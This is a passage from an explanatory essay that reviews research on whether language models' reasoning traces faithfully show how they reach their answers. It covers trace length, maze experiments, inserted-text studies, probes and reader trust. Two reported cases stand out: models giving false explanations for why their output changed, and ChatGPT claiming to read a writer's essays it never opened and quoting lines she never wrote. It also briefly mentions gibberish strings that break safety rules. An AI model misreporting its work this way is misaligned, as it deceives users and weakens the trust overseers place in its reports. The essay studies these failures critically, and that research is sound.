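A long trace therefore doesn't prove that a problem was hard. But these models, like the distilled ones, learned by copying, so the result is weaker evidence about models that developers trained with rewards.

### Similar effort, different methods

Yueqing Hu, who led both the study of copied traces and the one on effort settings, had also objected in a letter to *PNAS* that a trace may help the model write the right answer without being a faithful account of how the model reached it. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful for its length to predict human effort, just as people's accounts of their own thinking need not be accurate. They are right about length, which can be measured without reading the trace. For the same reason, the match between length and human effort is no evidence that the trace is faithful, and experiments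 that change the words in traces give some grounds for doubting that it is.

In the third letter, Marin Dujmović argues that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism. Hu and Wang report that he compares a bird with a car. Both usually take longer on a longer journey, but that does not mean the car has wings. De Varda and colleagues largely accept this. They say the match concerns how a sensible solver with limited resources would divide its effort between problems, and they do not claim that people and models follow the same steps.

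Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, looked for the match in abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for something. The difficulty of these problems is harder to see on the surface than that of syllogisms, where a phrase like "some A are not B" can signal a hard problem and a model might have learned to write more in response. In one of Arthur's problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to make something seem like part of the act. The solver has to decide which explains this better, that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the form of the question doesn't indicate that.

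The study used 160 such problems and 120 people, each of whom answered 40. Longer problems take longer to read, so Arthur adjusted for problem length. The correlations between trace length and human time then ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. The correlation was 0.20 for the ordinary chatbot V3 and 0.33 for R1, but this difference was not statistically significant, so it is again uncertain how much the special training adds.

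More reasoning did improve accuracy on the hardest third of Arthur's problems, which supports the idea that easy tasks had hidden the value of the traces. People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People chose the right answer 82.5% of the time on problems that R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes these shared errors as a sign that the models are reasoning. But with two options, guessing would produce about 47.8%, and some of these problems may have no clearly better answer, in which case any method would fail on them. Arthur also warns that the match does not justify anthropomorphizing the models or trusting their answers more.

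The resemblance weakens when researchers compare right and wrong answers to the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that reasoning models write more when they get a problem wrong than when they get it right, while people spend less time on their wrong attempts. As the title suggests, a struggling person may give up and guess, while a model keeps writing. People generally take longer on harder problems and models generally write more, so a correlation across problems would miss this difference.

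Sorting shows why such a correlation is weak evidence of method. A person putting playing cards in order and a computer sorting a list both take longer when there are more items, so their times could correlate almost perfectly even if they sort in different ways. How fast the time grows reveals more. If doubling the number of cards quadruples the time, the sorter may be comparing every card with every other, whereas a more efficient method would slow down much less. Hu and Wang's arithmetic comparisons are a step towards this kind of evidence because they vary one source of difficulty at a time.

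The correlation counts against the idea that models pad their answers with text of arbitrary length. It fits a model that works through more steps when a problem needs them, but also one that has learned how much people usually write about such problems. By using the phrase "cost of thinking" in their title, de Varda and colleagues assume that both people and models are thinking, but they measured response time and trace length. Researchers could better test whether models use the extra text by taking problems that a model cannot solve without a trace, shortening the trace by different amounts, and checking whether the harder problems need more of it.

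## Can the text of a trace be read as the model's reasoning?

The length of a trace does not show how a model got its answer, and Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should not rely on its words to learn this either. In a position paper they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, they ask other researchers to stop calling this text reasoning or thinking. They say these names give people false confidence in the answers and send research in unhelpful directions.

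### What the position paper denies

Kambhampati and colleagues make a fairly narrow claim, that a user can't read the trace as the logic that led to the answer. Some passages may make sense, they say, but a model trained on human solutions could write sensible steps without computing anything that corresponds to them. They accept that writing a trace improves answers, and they don't object to research into how the tokens help the network itself. They leave aside commands to other software and the question of whether models reason as people do, which they think is too hard to pin down.

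They suggest "derivational trace" as a neutral name, and also use it for the intermediate steps produced by people and conventional programs. The term may not be neutral enough, because a derivation is normally a series of steps that lead to a result, and whether the steps in a trace do so is disputed. Their other term, "intermediate tokens", assumes only that the text comes before the answer.

They also hypothesize that traces help by acting as learned additions to the prompt. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 30% of the time. Adding some particular text after the problem might raise this to 80%. Training could teach the model to write such text itself, and nothing in the training requires the text to make sense to people. Researchers already know of meaningless strings of characters that, when added to a prompt, get a model to break its safety rules.

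Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a model's trace is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the particular words hardly matter. He thinks models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching, which he calls "approximate retrieval".

As it stands, the hypothesis is compatible with almost any account of traces. If a model multiplying 14 by 15 writes "14 × 10 is 140, 14 × 5 is 70" and this makes it more likely to answer 210, the text is both sound working and a helpful addition to the prompt. To support their view of traces, Kambhampati and colleagues need evidence that the meaning of the text makes no difference.

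### Mazes with the wrong working

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in mazes, where a program can check every line of the working. Each maze was a 30-by-30 grid of cells, some of them walls. The working came from the A* algorithm, which keeps a list of cells it has found but not yet explored. For each cell, it adds two numbers: the steps from the start and an estimate of the steps remaining. The estimate is the distance to the goal along rows and columns, ignoring walls. A* explores the cell with the lowest total next. For example, a cell six steps from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, has a total of 11, so A* would explore it before a cell with a total of 13.

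The log of a search has a line for each cell that A* adds to its list and each cell it marks as finished. The researchers trained models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its log and a correct path. The models were small by current standards, with about 380 million parameters. Given a new maze, a model wrote its own log and then a path. A checking program replayed the log and rejected it if any line entered a wall, jumped to a cell that wasn't adjacent, or marked a cell as finished that had never been on the list. It also rejected the log if it led to a different path from the one the model gave.

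The researchers then trained new models on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the log from a different one. The logs still looked right, but their steps had nothing to do with the mazes they were paired with.

Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes. Those trained on correct logs solved 79.9%, and those trained on swapped logs solved 83.3%, although none of the logs they wrote was valid. In a second set of experiments, whose mazes were more open, models trained on swapped logs solved 89.1% and those trained on correct logs solved 56.2%. Accuracy dipped when the training data mixed correct and swapped logs. The researchers suggest that consistency in the logs matters more than correctness.

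The researchers also gave the models further training that rewarded correct paths, much as developers do with reasoning models. For the model trained on correct logs of open mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the corresponding model trained on the first kind of maze, that share stayed at about 98%.

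These results show that a trace can help without containing any relevant working, possibly because even irrelevant text lets the network do more computation. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at New York University got a similar benefit from strings of dots.

But the success of a model trained on swapped logs does not show that a model trained on correct logs ignores what it writes. On the first kind of maze, 97.7% of the correct paths from the model with correct training came with valid logs, even though the checker would reject a log of a thousand tokens for one bad line. That match is too close to dismiss as coincidence. It was weaker in a related test on mazes that needed longer logs than any in training, where between 52% and 62% of correct paths had valid logs, but longer logs also offer more chances for error.

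Valmeekam and colleagues found much the same when they further trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the results. However, they had again put the irrelevant logs into the training data themselves. A large model that has learned from human writing, and then from rewards on many kinds of problem, may have learned to use meaningful steps because they help. To find out, researchers have to examine the traces that such models write. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of large open models in which between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, which leaves many steps that did affect them.

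### Changing the words

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly changed the traces of three open models, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen3. They asked the models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each question, the models almost always included one particular item, such as Einstein. The researchers then inserted an instruction to leave Einstein out into the trace and let the model continue. Sometimes the reason given was mild, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and sometimes it was extreme, that the model hated humans.

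Of the 45,000 lists they collected, 30,000 had inserted text. The expected item appeared in more than 99% of the lists without inserted text, but in only 7% to 44% of those with it, depending on the model and the reason. The models were responding to the sentence's meaning, since a sentence about avoiding Einstein specifically removed Einstein from the lists.

This counts against the idea that the words in a trace hardly matter. It does not rule out the hypothesis that a trace works as a learned addition to the prompt, because a prompt can also work through its meaning. The evidence is also limited because the inserted text was an instruction and the questions had no right answer. A model might follow an inserted instruction such as "avoid Einstein" and still make no use of a step it wrote itself, such as "7 × 6 is 42".

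The researchers also asked the models why the item was missing. When the reason was hatred of humans, the three models acknowledged it in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases. With the milder reason, the figures were 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. Otherwise, the models usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. Hao and colleagues counted an answer as an acknowledgement only if it repeated the reason and presented it as the model's own. They also seem to have asked the question after every list, including those that still contained the item, which would make the rates look lower, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

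They describe the models as concealing the influence, but a model can give a wrong explanation without intending to hide anything. The trace was the better guide here because it showed why Einstein was missing, whereas the model usually gave the wrong reason when asked.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

The last section ended with a proposal to cut traces short and see whether models still get hard problems right. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b in *Reasoning Theater*. Most of them work at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally.

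Researchers used three methods to find out which answer the model was heading for at various points in a trace. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from activity inside the network. They also made the model answer immediately, and they had another language model read the trace so far and guess the answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the other language model can, the original model probably keeps writing after its answer is settled.

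This happened often on MMLU, where many questions only require recalling a fact. On GPQA-Diamond, where hard science questions take several steps, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's own account of the work, concludes that models "genuinely reason through hard problems, but coast through easy ones".

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is good but incomplete. On hard questions, a model made to answer early was often wrong, so it needed something that came later in the trace. That could have been the extra computation, as with the dots. But the other language model could follow the changing answer by reading the words, which would be impossible with dots, so the text did carry information about the answer the model was moving toward. The study does not show that each written step supported the next.

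Kambhampati and colleagues object to treating "aha" as a sign of sudden insight, because it only adds one more token to the text the model is continuing. Goodfire found that turning points such as "wait" and "aha" were twice as common in responses where the probe was less confident of the answer, but a particular "wait" did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction. Many such words in a trace are therefore some reason to doubt the answer, but a single one is little evidence of what has just happened in the network.

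The researchers then stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This cut token use by 68% on MMLU and 33% on the harder questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. So even on hard problems, a good part of the trace may come after the answer is settled.

### Do traces mislead the people who read them?

If only part of a trace is informative, readers may not be able to tell which part. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how traces affect people who cannot check the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each of them eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus each time they judged an answer correctly.

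Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
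| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The study's figures do not support the claim the position paper cites it for, that traces and summaries make people more likely to accept wrong answers than the answer alone does. People who saw a trace accepted more answers overall, but the whole increase was in right answers. Only the one-sided argument raised the acceptance of wrong answers. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of four points could easily be due to chance.

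Other results give more support to the worry about false trust. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct, little better than chance. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. The trace may have persuaded them, or people who already believed an answer may have been more likely to call its trace helpful.

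Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, but only 56.5% of the traces, had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Yet a different model had written those arguments to defend answers that DeepSeek-R1 had already given. Readers' feeling that they understand is evidently poor evidence that a text is faithful.

### Does the name matter?

In Melanie Mitchell's summary of the research for Quanta Magazine, traces improve results, their text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and a lot of it is useless and can be removed. The experiments fit all three claims, though less of the text seems to be removable on hard problems.

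Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an August podcast interview, presents the interviewee's view that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. She argues that scientists lack adequate ways to measure it, and suggests adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. The interview also cites Clever Hans as a warning. In the early 1900s, this horse seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof and usually getting them right. A psychologist discovered that he was reacting to tiny movements by his questioners, and that he failed when they didn't know the answer themselves. Finding this out required changing the conditions, since checking his answers would never have revealed it. Experiments that alter or interrupt a trace follow the same approach.

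Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, cares less about the name. He told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". This can be tested without using mental terms. A* will find a path through any maze that has one. The model trained on correct logs solved 79.9% of mazes like those in its training and none of the cave-like ones, so it had not learned to apply A* reliably, however convincing its logs were. Like Shanahan's condition for trust, this standard is higher than what the word "reasoning" ordinarily requires.

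Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is the most confident of the three that the human word "reasoning" fits. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the unit distance proof had relied on outside tools such as Lean, a program that checks proofs, he said the model reasoned as a human would and added that humans don't use Lean. He also dismissed a well-known study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain difficulty. He blamed the failures on a quirk of training that he said GPT-5.5 and later models do not have.

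If he is right about the newer models, they may come closer to meeting Linzen's test. But neither that nor the proof shows that the model works as a human does, and OpenAI's rewritten summary of the trace can't show whether it does. Bubeck also said it is more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it. That is reasonable for someone trying to speed up science, but "as a human would" is a claim about how the models work.

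### The case for taking the words literally

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT literally understands, believes and reasons. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers that it is Paris. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. On their view, answering is also an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. They add that anything that can choose actions to reach its goals and answers to fit questions can reason.

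Shevlin defends mental words as a harmless way of speaking, but Cappelen and Dever spend a chapter arguing that "ChatGPT understands questions" is not metaphor, loose talk or pretence. They set aside the question of consciousness as too hard.

Unfaithful traces would probably not trouble them. They point out that people learn about one another's minds without examining brains, and they see no reason to treat language models differently. They also call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system has no mental abilities. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

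The best objection is that a good answer alone does not show that anyone understood the question. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that when a chatbot writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its usual meaning and is true. But they argue that this standard is easy to meet, because a sentence can get its meaning from the conventions of the language even if the system that produced it has no beliefs or intentions. For example, a recorded station announcement that the next train goes to Leeds can be true, though the announcement system has no beliefs about trains.

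They discuss a case that also casts doubt on the simple observations. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it would read them as an editor would, then praised them. When she grew suspicious, it said it was reading "every word", but it had not retrieved the essays, and it quoted lines she had never written. One of Cappelen and Dever's starting observations is that ChatGPT will read over a person's work if asked to edit it. Someone watching the start of Guinzburg's conversation would have reported that it was reading her essays, and would have been wrong.

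Cappelen and Dever could reply that people bluff too. A student who pretends to have read a novel still has beliefs, and may reason cleverly about how to avoid being caught. This is a fair defense of the claim that ChatGPT has a mind. But it means that an observer sometimes has to find out how a system produced its words before saying what it did. For example, a model that looks up 25 × 16 and a model that works it out both give the right answer. Even if Cappelen and Dever's argument shows that models can reason, it cannot show that a model reasoned its way to a particular answer, or that the trace records how.

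The further requirements depend on what reasoning is, and Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a wide range of views in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a person who draws an inference must take the premises to support the conclusion, which a system without beliefs could not do. More lenient accounts, some meant to include animals, require only general procedures that go beyond stored pairs of inputs and outputs.

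Millière and Buckner describe a network that learned to follow chains of variables in short programs. Given that a equals b and b equals 7, for example, it could work out that a is 7. Researchers intervened on the network and found that its method did not depend on particular names or numbers. The method comes close to reasoning in the lenient sense, and it runs inside the network, where a reader of a trace would not see it.
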